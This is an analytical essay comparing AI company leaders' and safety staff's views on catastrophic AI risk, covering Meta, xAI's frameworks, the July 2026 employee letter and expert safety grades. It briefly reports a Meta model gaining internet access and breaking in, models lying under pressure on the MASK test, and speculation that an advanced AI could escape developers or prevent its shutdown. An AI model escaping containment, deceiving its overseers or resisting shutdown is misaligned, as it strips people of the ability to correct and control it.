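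In July, Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk before safeguards, but "moderate or lower" for loss of control. Weeks later, Meta disclosed the break-in. A configuration error had given the model access to the internet, so the incident doesn't prove the rating wrong, but it suggests that the safety of a model with that rating can depend heavily on how well people contain it.

Meta also uses outside evaluators and tests. Besides Apollo Research and Irregular, it has used PropensityBench, a set of tests from researchers at the University of Maryland and the company Scale AI, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Zuckerberg says outside testing already happens "in several areas". This falls short of the embedded evaluators Amodei wants, who could examine areas the company had not thought to ask them to test.

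One of the framework's criteria is hard to reconcile with the September post. It limits the framework to catastrophes whose effects are immediate or can't feasibly be remedied, and Meta leaves slower or partly remediable ones to its other safety processes. Customers and courts mostly punish a company after something has gone wrong. The threat of punishment may deter carelessness, but if it fails, customers and courts can't correct the mistake.

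Meta no longer dismisses the risk, though LeCun still does. Zuckerberg accepts that people could lose control of AI, and Meta has a written policy for preventing it, but he rejects the coordinated slowdown. He probably also thinks catastrophe is much less likely than Amodei does, given his complaint to NBC about "rhetoric that is filled with doom", though he gives no probability in the essay. Some of his senior staff disagree with him about the remedy. Meta's chief scientist and safety director signed the July 2026 employee letter, as did Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research.

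## What does xAI's record add to Elon Musk's warnings?

Elon Musk puts the chance of AI going badly at up to 20%, close to Dario Amodei's 25%. Yet in February 2026 former employees of xAI, the company Musk founded, said it no longer had a working safety team. Musk replied that everyone there was responsible for safety.

### From "summoning the demon" to Grok 4

Musk's warning to MIT students in October 2014 was more tentative than most retellings. According to CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential threats, he said that "if I had to guess", AI was probably humanity's biggest. He compared building AI to summoning a demon and said he was "increasingly inclined" to want regulatory oversight. He was ranking AI against other threats, so the remark doesn't show how likely he thought a disaster was.

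In September 2023, after a closed meeting with US senators, Musk told reporters there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all", adding, "I think it's low" (Fung, in *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*). He had founded xAI that year and had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in frontier development.

His estimate was higher by March 2024, when he told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. That October, while raising billions of dollars for xAI, he told a conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was a 10% to 20% chance "that it goes bad" (Fortune, 2024). AI could go bad without ending humanity, so the fact that he gave the same range for both suggests that the figures are rough.

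By July 2025 Musk sounded more resigned. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model, he again predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would go badly, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune (2025)).

### Who will be in charge

Musk now expects people to lose control of AI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that he doubted people could stay in charge of something "vastly more intelligent" than they are, and that he wanted to make sure humans are at least "along for the ride". Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes the conversation at length and credits Musk for admitting this, but points out that Musk still plans to build such an AI. In another interview that year, Musk said it was unlikely that humans would still be in control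 in ten years, and he called his forecast "a message of optimism".

This changes how to read his 10% to 20%. Let c be the chance that AI ends up in charge and b the chance that an AI in charge turns out badly for people. Leaving other disasters aside,

P(AI goes bad) = c × b

If Musk put the chance of humans permanently losing control at 90%, and the chance of that ending in catastrophe at 17% (invented figures), he would get an overall risk of about 15%, the middle of his range. But someone who counts any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe would call the same forecast a 90% risk. Meta's safety framework assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow a loss of control, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control. Musk, by contrast, seems to think that losing control will probably turn out fine. If losing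 control itself counts as a catastrophe, he may be the most pessimistic of the company leaders, even though Amodei's published percentage is higher.

When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, Musk answered, "Dario is right." Bates (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, reported this as backing for the slowdown. Altman also agreed and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complains that Musk gave up nothing by agreeing. President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, and by 17 September Grech had seen neither Musk nor Altman defend it publicly.

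The endorsement is also in tension with Musk's plans. He had told Patel that in five years his companies would probably be launching more AI computing power into space every year than the total then on Earth. Companies could in principle build that much hardware and still limit what their models can do, but Musk did not explain how in his three-word endorsement.

Three weeks later, Musk described a future dominated by AI as a possible success. He had long warned that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, something like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. In October he said humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

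### An AI that seeks the truth

If people can't control a superintelligence, they have to give it good values before it becomes smarter than they are. Musk has chosen truth as the value to instil. At the Grok 4 launch, he called truth-seeking the most important thing for AI safety and compared AI to a "super genius child" that will outsmart its parents but can still learn to be honourable (Engadget, 2025).

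Musk told Patel that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that an AI with that goal has to care about truth because a deluded mind can't discover new physics. He argued that it would also be curious about everything, including what becomes of humanity, and that because people are more interesting than rocks, it would want human civilisation to continue and expand.

The case for "truth-seeking" AI is partly sensible. An honest model would be much easier to oversee, and Demis Hassabis and Jakub Pachocki both worry about models that deceive the people checking them. But "truth-seeking" can mean either forming accurate beliefs or telling people the truth. An AI needs only accurate beliefs to do physics, so it could understand the world perfectly and still lie to people about it.

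The main weakness of this argument is that knowing what is true doesn't determine which goals to pursue. Musk gave a counterexample himself when he told Patel that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union must have been very truth-seeking, or their technology wouldn't have worked. He meant that someone can seek the truth inside a bad system, but his example also implies that someone who seeks the truth can build rockets for a murderous government.

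Musk relies on curiosity to make the AI protect people. Mowshowitz objects that a superintelligence would compare humans with everything else it could make from the same energy, rather than with rocks, and might find some of that more interesting. Musk thinks robots would be duller than people because they are all the same, but an AI that wanted variety could build different ones. Being interesting also doesn't guarantee good treatment, since biologists find mice interesting and many of those mice live in cages and die in experiments.

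Musk could add concern for humans as a separate value. He told Patel he would remind Grok, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." If that worked, it would give Grok the missing value, but a commitment to truth does little to make a model keep its values in unfamiliar situations, which is the problem that worries Pachocki. Musk does support one line of research that could help. He praised Anthropic's work on interpretability, or tracing what happens inside a model, and he wants good "debuggers" that can find where a model's reasoning went wrong.

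### What xAI's safety framework requires

xAI (2025) issued a Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025 that covered malicious use and loss of control. In December xAI (2025) replaced it with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, partly to comply with a new Californian law. That law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so the framework covers disasters far smaller than the ones Musk warns about. xAI (2026) rewrote the document again in June 2026 and took out the numbers.

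| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No number |
| Dishonesty under pressure | The model must lie less than half the time on a test called MASK | No number |
| Condition for release | The limits above, weighed against other factors | xAI judges the risks "acceptable", with a safety margin |
| Publishing test results | xAI "may" share them at major releases | xAI will document its assessments, with no section on public transparency |

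MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when pressured to lie. The December limit allowed xAI to release a model that lied in 49% of such cases. That model would presumably lie much less often in ordinary use, because MASK is designed to elicit lies, and xAI wrote that its models showed no high levels of "concerning propensities" in real-world settings. The limit is still very loose for a company whose founder considers truth the key to safety. Under the June text, outsiders can't check whether xAI has met its own standard, because the company alone decides what is acceptable.

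The June version does have some advantages. It covers manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year.

Both versions describe exact loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative". This doesn't necessarily contradict Musk, since you can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat you. But both versions then say only that a superintelligence "hypothetically might" escape its developers, whereas Musk told Patel it would be "foolish" to assume that anyone could keep control. The company's emergency measures also assume that people stay in control. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a running system that makes a disaster materially more likely, but if Musk's forecast is right, a sufficiently advanced AI could prevent the shutdown.

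### The missing report on Grok 4

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Fourteen months later it released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on a model's capabilities, risks and test results that developers usually publish alongside it. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Google and OpenAI had published such reports late, but that xAI appeared not to have published one at all.

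Dan Hendrycks, who was advising xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but his complaint was easy to check. xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed.

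That month, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised, and Musk blamed the incident on the model being "too compliant to user prompts". Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own, so it had searched for its maker's to match it. The company changed Grok's instructions to stop this.

xAI's record then improved for a while. The August framework came six weeks after the launch, and the company began to publish model cards, which serve the same purpose as system cards. Norman Mu, who led a safety team there, listed the framework and "our first model cards" among the team's achievements when he said goodbye in early 2026.

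### "Everyone's job is safety"

Mu left during a wave of departures that followed SpaceX's purchase of xAI. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder in charge of research and safety, announced his exit on 10 February, a day after Tony Wu, a co-founder who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, announced his (Fortune (2026)). By mid-March only two of the twelve co-founders remained, and Musk said that xAI "wasn't built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026)).

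Two former employees gave The Verge a harsher account. One called safety "a dead org at xAI" and said the company had let the safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters. The other said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," and claimed that Musk was deliberately making the model less restrained because he saw safety as a form of censorship. A new organisation chart that Musk shared showed no safety team. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports their claims alongside Musk's explanation that he had reorganised the company to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people.

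Both critics were anonymous, and much of their complaint was about sexual content, which isn't a catastrophic risk. Some of their colleagues may have left for other reasons. Mowshowitz points out that employees whose xAI shares had become SpaceX stock could now afford to leave.

Musk's reply makes the central claim more credible, however, because he defended having no safety team instead of denying it. "Everyone's job is safety," he wrote, and safety was "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and rocket. Mowshowitz answers that both companies do have safety teams. Musk is right that a department without power achieves little, but a company can fix that by giving it power. If everyone is responsible for safety, it is unclear who can stop a release. The comparison with rockets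 is also weak on Musk's own view of AI, because engineers can build a better rocket after one explodes but may not get a second attempt after an AI takes control.

A lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, gives a different account of who was to blame. Kim claims the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). His lawyers blame Ba. They say Musk told Ba to follow the law and set up safety processes, but Ba ignored him, tried to avoid safety tests required in the EU and preferred a riskier model to a less capable one (eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*). These are one side's allegations. If they are true, Musk was sincere enough in his concern to tell Ba to act on it, but Ba, whom he had put in charge of safety,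 didn't do so.

### Why a worried leader may do little

It is tempting to conclude that Musk doesn't mean what he says. He may not, but his record is also what one might expect from someone who sincerely holds his beliefs. The case for a precaution depends on how much it lowers the risk:

benefit = P(catastrophe without the precaution) − P(catastrophe with it)

Suppose one leader puts the risk at 20% and thinks a safety team would lower it to 19.9%. Another puts it at 2% and thinks the team would lower it to 1%. The second leader expects ten times as much benefit from the team, despite being far less worried.

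Musk believes that nobody can control a superintelligence and that the outcome will depend on its values. If he also believes that ordinary safety training teaches models to hide the truth, as the former employee's remark about censorship suggests, he might expect a conventional safety team to be useless or even harmful. Amodei states a similar level of risk but thinks careful developers can make it very small, so he has a much stronger reason to take precautions. A leader's p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to how the company behaves unless you also know what the leader thinks would reduce the risk.

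xAI's record is also a poor guide to what its staff believe. Almost nobody from xAI signed the July 2026 employee letter, although Musk endorsed much the same idea two months later. The company's remaining engineers may be unworried or afraid to speak. One of The Verge's sources said that people there survive by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants". Most of the safety staff had apparently left by July, so the lack of signatures is little evidence of what they believed.

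## How do the companies compare on the same measure?

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published an open letter that their colleagues could sign, and a panel of outside experts graded each of the five companies on safety. Both allow better comparisons than the leaders' statements, which can't be used to rank the companies because the leaders were answering different questions at different times.

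### What the July letter asked for

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The signers argue that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. They add that people may then need to slow AI development, but competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, and the means of doing so together don't exist yet. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

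The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. The letter doesn't say what the tools would be. Experts who spoke to Nolan had in mind a neutral, government-backed way to verify that every company was really slowing down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the letter attracted so many people because it separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one.

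Two of the objections in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* are about whether the request makes sense. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies' leaders that "they could just stop". That is a fair challenge to a chief executive, but a research engineer who signed can't stop a company's work. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signers could reply that they want the tools because neither country will trust the other to slow down without a way to check.

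The letter's website presents it as a statement from employees. An OpenAI employee who signed under the online name roon referred to the organisers only as "PTF people". OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The Next Web reports no endorsement from Google or Meta, and Mark Zuckerberg criticised his rivals' talk of doom that same day.

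| Company | Leaders who signed | Some of the safety staff who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann | Jan Leike, Evan Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist), Mark Chen (chief research officer), co-founder Wojciech Zaremba | Saachi Jain (head of safety), Bowen Baker, Micah Carroll |
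| Google DeepMind and Google | Jasjeet Sekhon (chief strategy officer) | Anca Dragan (head of AI safety and alignment), Rohin Shah, Victoria Krakovna |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao (chief scientist), Dawn Song (vice-president of AI research) | Summer Yue (director of alignment and risk), Miles Turpin |
| xAI | None named | None named |

Amodei is the only chief executive of the five companies among the leading signers. The leading signers include at least one Meta leader and none from xAI, whereas two xAI co-founders and no Meta leader signed the 2023 extinction statement.

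### Signers per company and per employee

The best breakdown by company comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list of 1,134 signers that a GitHub user saved on 28 July. Andrew Trask, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, looked up how many employees three of the companies had on LinkedIn that day. The table combines the two sources.

| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers per 100 staff |
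|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2 |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9 |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – | – |
| All others | 18 | 2% | – | – |

Trask's own rates are slightly higher for Anthropic (9.8%) and OpenAI (3.3%). He counted signers by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, so he may have double-counted some signers who also left a comment.

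Mowshowitz calls xAI the only company "conspicuously missing". The list of signers shows that at most eight can have come from xAI, since only 18 worked outside the four largest groups and at least ten of those were at Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon.

Google's rate depends heavily on whether the signers are divided by DeepMind's staff or by all of Alphabet's, Google's parent company. The list gives the employer of nearly all 191 signers as "Google", and at least one works in its cloud business, so dividing all of them by DeepMind's staff probably slightly overstates DeepMind's rate. Alphabet employs well over 100,000 people, which puts the company-wide rate below 0.2%. That staff count includes many people who work on advertising, maps or phones and have no particular reason to sign a letter about automated AI research.

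Meta's rate has the same problem, because most of its tens of thousands of employees don't build frontier models. Its 62 signers are roughly one in a thousand of its staff, which is too close to the rate for all of Google to tell which company is ahead. The rate for Meta's AI division alone would be much higher.

The gap between Anthropic and the other two companies with LinkedIn figures is harder to explain away. An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee and five times as likely as a DeepMind employee. LinkedIn's totals are approximate because people write their own profiles, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to close the gap. For OpenAI to match Anthropic's rate, its true headcount would have to be about 3,450, a third of its LinkedIn figure. DeepMind's would have to be about 2,000, a fifth of its LinkedIn figure. Different mixes of jobs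 could explain more of the gap, because a company with proportionally more researchers and fewer salespeople would probably have a larger share of signers even if its researchers held the same views as those at other companies.

The total kept growing after 28 July, reaching 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about the letter and later passing 1,300. He gives no breakdown by company for the larger total, so the first-day figures remain the best basis for comparison.

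### What a signature leaves out

Signing was easier at some companies than at others, so some of Anthropic's lead must reflect how comfortable employees felt about signing. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, several founders and the company itself, while a Meta employee was asking for something that Zuckerberg would reject outright in September. Anonymity made signing a little easier. Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, kept their names off the public list, although they presumably still had to trust the organisers with their names.

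Leaders' approval seems to affect how many employees sign. In October 2025, a much stronger statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at any of the five companies signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts the current employees who did: six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI and none at Meta or xAI.

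That is 15 people, compared with 1,054 from the same three companies who signed the July letter. The number is smaller partly because the demand was stronger and partly because the Hugging Face incident had not yet happened. Anthropic's signing rate per employee was still nearly three times OpenAI's, about the same ratio as in July. This may mean that Anthropic's lead doesn't come only from its leaders' example, but the evidence is weak. With two fewer signers at Anthropic, the ratio would fall below two.

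Letters also spread through friends and teams, so first-day counts are especially sensitive to who knows whom. Someone whose whole team signs on the first morning hears about the letter at once, while an equally worried person in another building may hear about it a week later or never. Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers concentrated on senior people, so that the signing rate among well-known researchers was much higher than the roughly 4% across the three companies.

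The list is also not limited to safety staff. The signers include a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic, a labour economist at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta. Hundreds of others gave their title as "Member of Technical Staff" or gave none. It is therefore impossible to tell from the list how many safety researchers signed, and calculating a signing rate for each company would also require knowing how many it employs.

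As with the 2023 extinction statement, people with very different estimates of the danger could sign in good conscience. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed while saying he doesn't know "whether or when" a slowdown will be necessary, only that having no plan for one would be negligent. Jacob Coxon signed two months before resigning from Anthropic in protest, and Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming product, Claude Code, signed the same text.

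Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complains that the letter hides this disagreement. He writes that experts differ over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, yet the letter says only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". He also points out that "emerging risks" could mean current models breaking out of their test environments or future models replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is as ambiguous as possible but thinks this was the right choice, because a more explicit letter would have had fewer signers. He is probably right about that, but readers can't tell from the letter which signers are mildly cautious and which are terrified.

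About 90% of Anthropic's employees had not signed the letter by the end of the first day. They may have disagreed with it, thought it too weak or been busy.

### Half the signatures, a fifth of the staff

Most headlines about the letter gave a single total for "AI workers". Of those signers, 47% were from Anthropic, so the company accounts for nearly half of any average across them. Among the three companies with LinkedIn figures, Anthropic has 21% of the staff but 51% of the signers.

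The effect on a pooled figure is easy to calculate. If a is the percentage of Anthropic's signers who hold some opinion, b is the percentage at the other companies, and w is Anthropic's share of the people counted, then

pooled percentage = w × a + (1 − w) × b

In an invented example, 60% of the signers at Anthropic and 30% of those at OpenAI and at Google think current alignment methods will fail. The combined figure is 45% if each signer counts once, and 36% if the companies are weighted by number of employees. A newspaper could report either number as the view of "AI company staff", though neither matches the figure for any of the three companies.

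Pooling can also create a false trend. If Anthropic's share of the people counted rose from a half to two-thirds, the pooled figure would rise from 45% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. Anyone comparing open letters or surveys from different dates should therefore check which companies the people came from before concluding that the industry has become more worried.

Weighting by headcount corrects only for the uneven numbers. People who sign a letter about risk may differ from their colleagues who don't, and weighting can't show what those colleagues think. It is safer to report each company separately and state that there are few people to report on at Meta and especially xAI.

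### How outside experts grade the companies

The second measure covers companies instead of individuals. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June 2026, before the July letter, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

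One indicator covers how openly a company and its leaders talk about extreme risks, including whether they publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe and whether they raise the subject themselves, with evidence. It is based on how frequent, specific and prominent their statements are. Blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements count, but technical papers, model cards and safety frameworks don't, because other indicators cover them.

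The institute describes each company on this indicator in words:

- **Anthropic** and its leaders have been among "the most consistent and proactive communicators" of extreme risks, but the company has weakened its own commitments as its warnings have become sharper.
- **OpenAI** and its leaders sometimes discuss extreme risks, and Altman has become slightly more optimistic.
- **Google DeepMind's** leaders regularly discuss them in interviews, while Google's leaders do not.
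- **Meta** has historically said little, but has put more emphasis on catastrophic risks since it changed its AI leadership in 2025.
- **xAI** says nothing about them as a company, although Elon Musk does.

The entry on OpenAI is out of date. Altman's call for a slowdown, Pachocki's essay and the proposal to limit superintelligence all came after 3 June.

The entry on Meta is more favourable than the evidence justifies. In its previous edition, from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Meta and its leaders "rarely address extreme risks". The first new evidence in the 2026 entry is Meta's safety framework, which the indicator's own definition excludes. The next is a paper that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote before he joined the company. The institute also dropped Yann LeCun's dismissive remarks because he had left Meta. Zuckerberg's later essay on superintelligence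 is better evidence of a change, but it was not available to the institute in June.

This indicator is one of ten in the information sharing area and has no separate grade. The experts could weight each indicator as they liked. The table shows the grades the Future of Life Institute published for information sharing, for existential safety and overall. The overall score runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

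| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |

Existential safety covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. A company gets no credit for worry alone. The experts found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which did better than the rest mainly because they have published more research and helped more outside researchers. Several experts described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement.

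xAI's fall from a D to an F overall partly reflects silence. It failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, and answering is itself an indicator. But the experts also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and the Future of Life Institute advised the company to build one.

### Whose standards are these?

The institute is not neutral, because it wants a ban on superintelligence until the technology is demonstrably safe and the public supports it. The October 2025 statement was its own, and signing it is one of the index's indicators, so a company can improve its grade by agreeing with the institute. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". According to Axios, several of the experts share his concerns. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

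Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet will give poor marks to every company that is trying, so that view probably lowers the grades more than it changes the order of the companies. The order could still be biased in favour of companies that talk the way the institute does, and Anthropic talks that way more than Meta. Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly. Meta has released many models that way, so the complaint could apply to its grade too.

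The institute relies mostly on what companies publish and says it can't verify most of their claims, so a company that does careful work in private will score badly, and one that writes well about mediocre work may score too well. The institute also warns that statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### Where the letter and the grades agree

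The companies rank in the same order on both measures. Anthropic is first by number of signers and by overall grade, followed by OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The letter can't have influenced the grades, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in early June. But the measures are not fully independent, because a company that encourages its staff to talk about extreme risk will tend to have more signers and earn a better grade for communication.

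The index and the signatures also match on which companies have changed, which is harder to explain by a company's long-standing habits. Meta rose from sixth to fourth among the companies in the index, and its chief scientist signed a letter about losing control of AI three years after its leaders did not sign the extinction statement. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and almost none of its staff signed the letter.

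The leading companies are further apart in signing rates than in expert grades. Anthropic's employees signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, either because they are more worried or because they feel freer to say so. Yet the experts did not think Anthropic was better prepared, and gave both companies a D+ for existential safety. Meta and xAI both got an F in that area, although Meta had 62 signers and xAI had at most eight.

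A company's grade is also weak evidence of whether its senior safety staff would sign the request. Hubinger, Jain, Dragan and Yue all signed it, and their employers' overall grades range from C+ to D+.

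## Do safety staff at different companies agree with one another?

Safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who speak publicly mostly agree that AI could cause a catastrophe and that nobody has an adequate plan for aligning superintelligence. They disagree about how hard alignment is and whether a leading company is a good place to work on it. The best chance to compare their views came in September 2026, when current and former employees of all three companies responded to the same resignation.

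### What Coxon said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He gave his reasons in seven posts on X, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Coxon criticized the two companies for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff do understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to be careful. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes Coxon's suggestion that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving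 model capabilities".

Coxon's comparison has some value because few people have worked inside both companies. But he had been at Anthropic for only about four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he didn't work on a safety team at either company. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He quit because of that pressure and because models were getting harder to monitor. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so his posts are hard to dismiss as marketing for the company, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

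### What his colleagues confirmed

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the replies of people who worked, or had recently worked, at the leading companies.

| Person | Employer | What the reply claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | A probability (more than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade) and the lack of a plan |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | The lack of a "viable scientific plan" for the risks of recursive self-improvement |
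| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Fear of the pace, which he called "frankly terrifying" |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | Fear, strong enough that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | That many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |

Zeteo describes Wang, Wolfe and Thomas only as technical staff, so their posts may reflect the views of researchers in general as much as those of safety teams. Turner says his job at DeepMind was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone.

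The replies did not all endorse the same thing. Hubinger and Turner were responding to Coxon's post about what AI developers believe, while Wang was responding to the one that accused both companies of irresponsibility. Wang called it "a common sentiment amongst my peers", but may have meant the fear rather than the accusation. Hubinger said that Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's accusation. So two people at the same company could both back Coxon in public while disagreeing about whether their employer is acting irresponsibly.

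Only Hubinger gave a number, and he may not be the most pessimistic of the five. Wolfe wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but he thought that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and stay on the narrow path between the bad outcomes. Taken literally, that makes a good future less likely than not unless the pace changes. Zeteo mocks him for being "heartened" by one of the companies responsible, so he had some hope too. Thomas's offer reveals very little about his estimate. If he meant one percentage point, it implies only that he puts the risk at 1% or more.

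Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote that across the industry "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks gave no figures, so his claim about seniority is an informed impression. Senior people may know more about coming models, or they may feel freer to tell a colleague that they are concerned. Two OpenAI safety employees also wrote that week, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down, according to paddo.

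None of this shows what the typical safety researcher thinks. Zvi Mowshowitz called the week a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a view they already held once they see others do so. That would explain why so many spoke up at once, but a safety researcher who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little to gain by saying so that week. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who doesn't work at these companies, wrote that many of their employees share Coxon's views but that he was "not sure it's a majority" (Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*).

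### Comments from July, and the gaps at Meta and xAI

Some staff had stated their views publicly six weeks earlier, in personal comments attached to the July 2026 employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Those comments could not have been written in response to Coxon, so they are a useful check on the September replies.

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company would stop alone and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks to raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment, and feared that work to reduce the risks would fall behind. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years testing what AI can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Rahtz wanted "much, much better coordination" to avoid catastrophic harm.

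Like Wolfe, all three were worried mainly about speed, and none gave a probability. Their views seem more alike than their employers' views. Rahtz sounds like an OpenAI employee, even though Google says little about extreme risks. Gao, Carroll and Wolfe are some evidence against Coxon's claim that people at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake. He could still be right about most of the company, since few of its employees work on safety.

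There is much less evidence from Meta. Dawn Song commented that tests called CyberGym and ExploitGym show AI agents finding and exploiting flaws in real software, which could allow "cyberattacks at scale" without proper safeguards. Song runs research, not safety, and someone could give this warning while thinking extinction very unlikely. Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk, signed the letter, but her signature doesn't show how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Unlike Hubinger, neither has said publicly whether their company has a plan that will work.

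xAI's safety staff have made no statement to compare, and most of the people who could have made one had apparently left by July. Generalisations about "the labs' safety teams" are based on evidence from three companies and a little from a fourth.

### One profession with several employers

The language is similar because many of these people know each other's work and have written papers together. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned, wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

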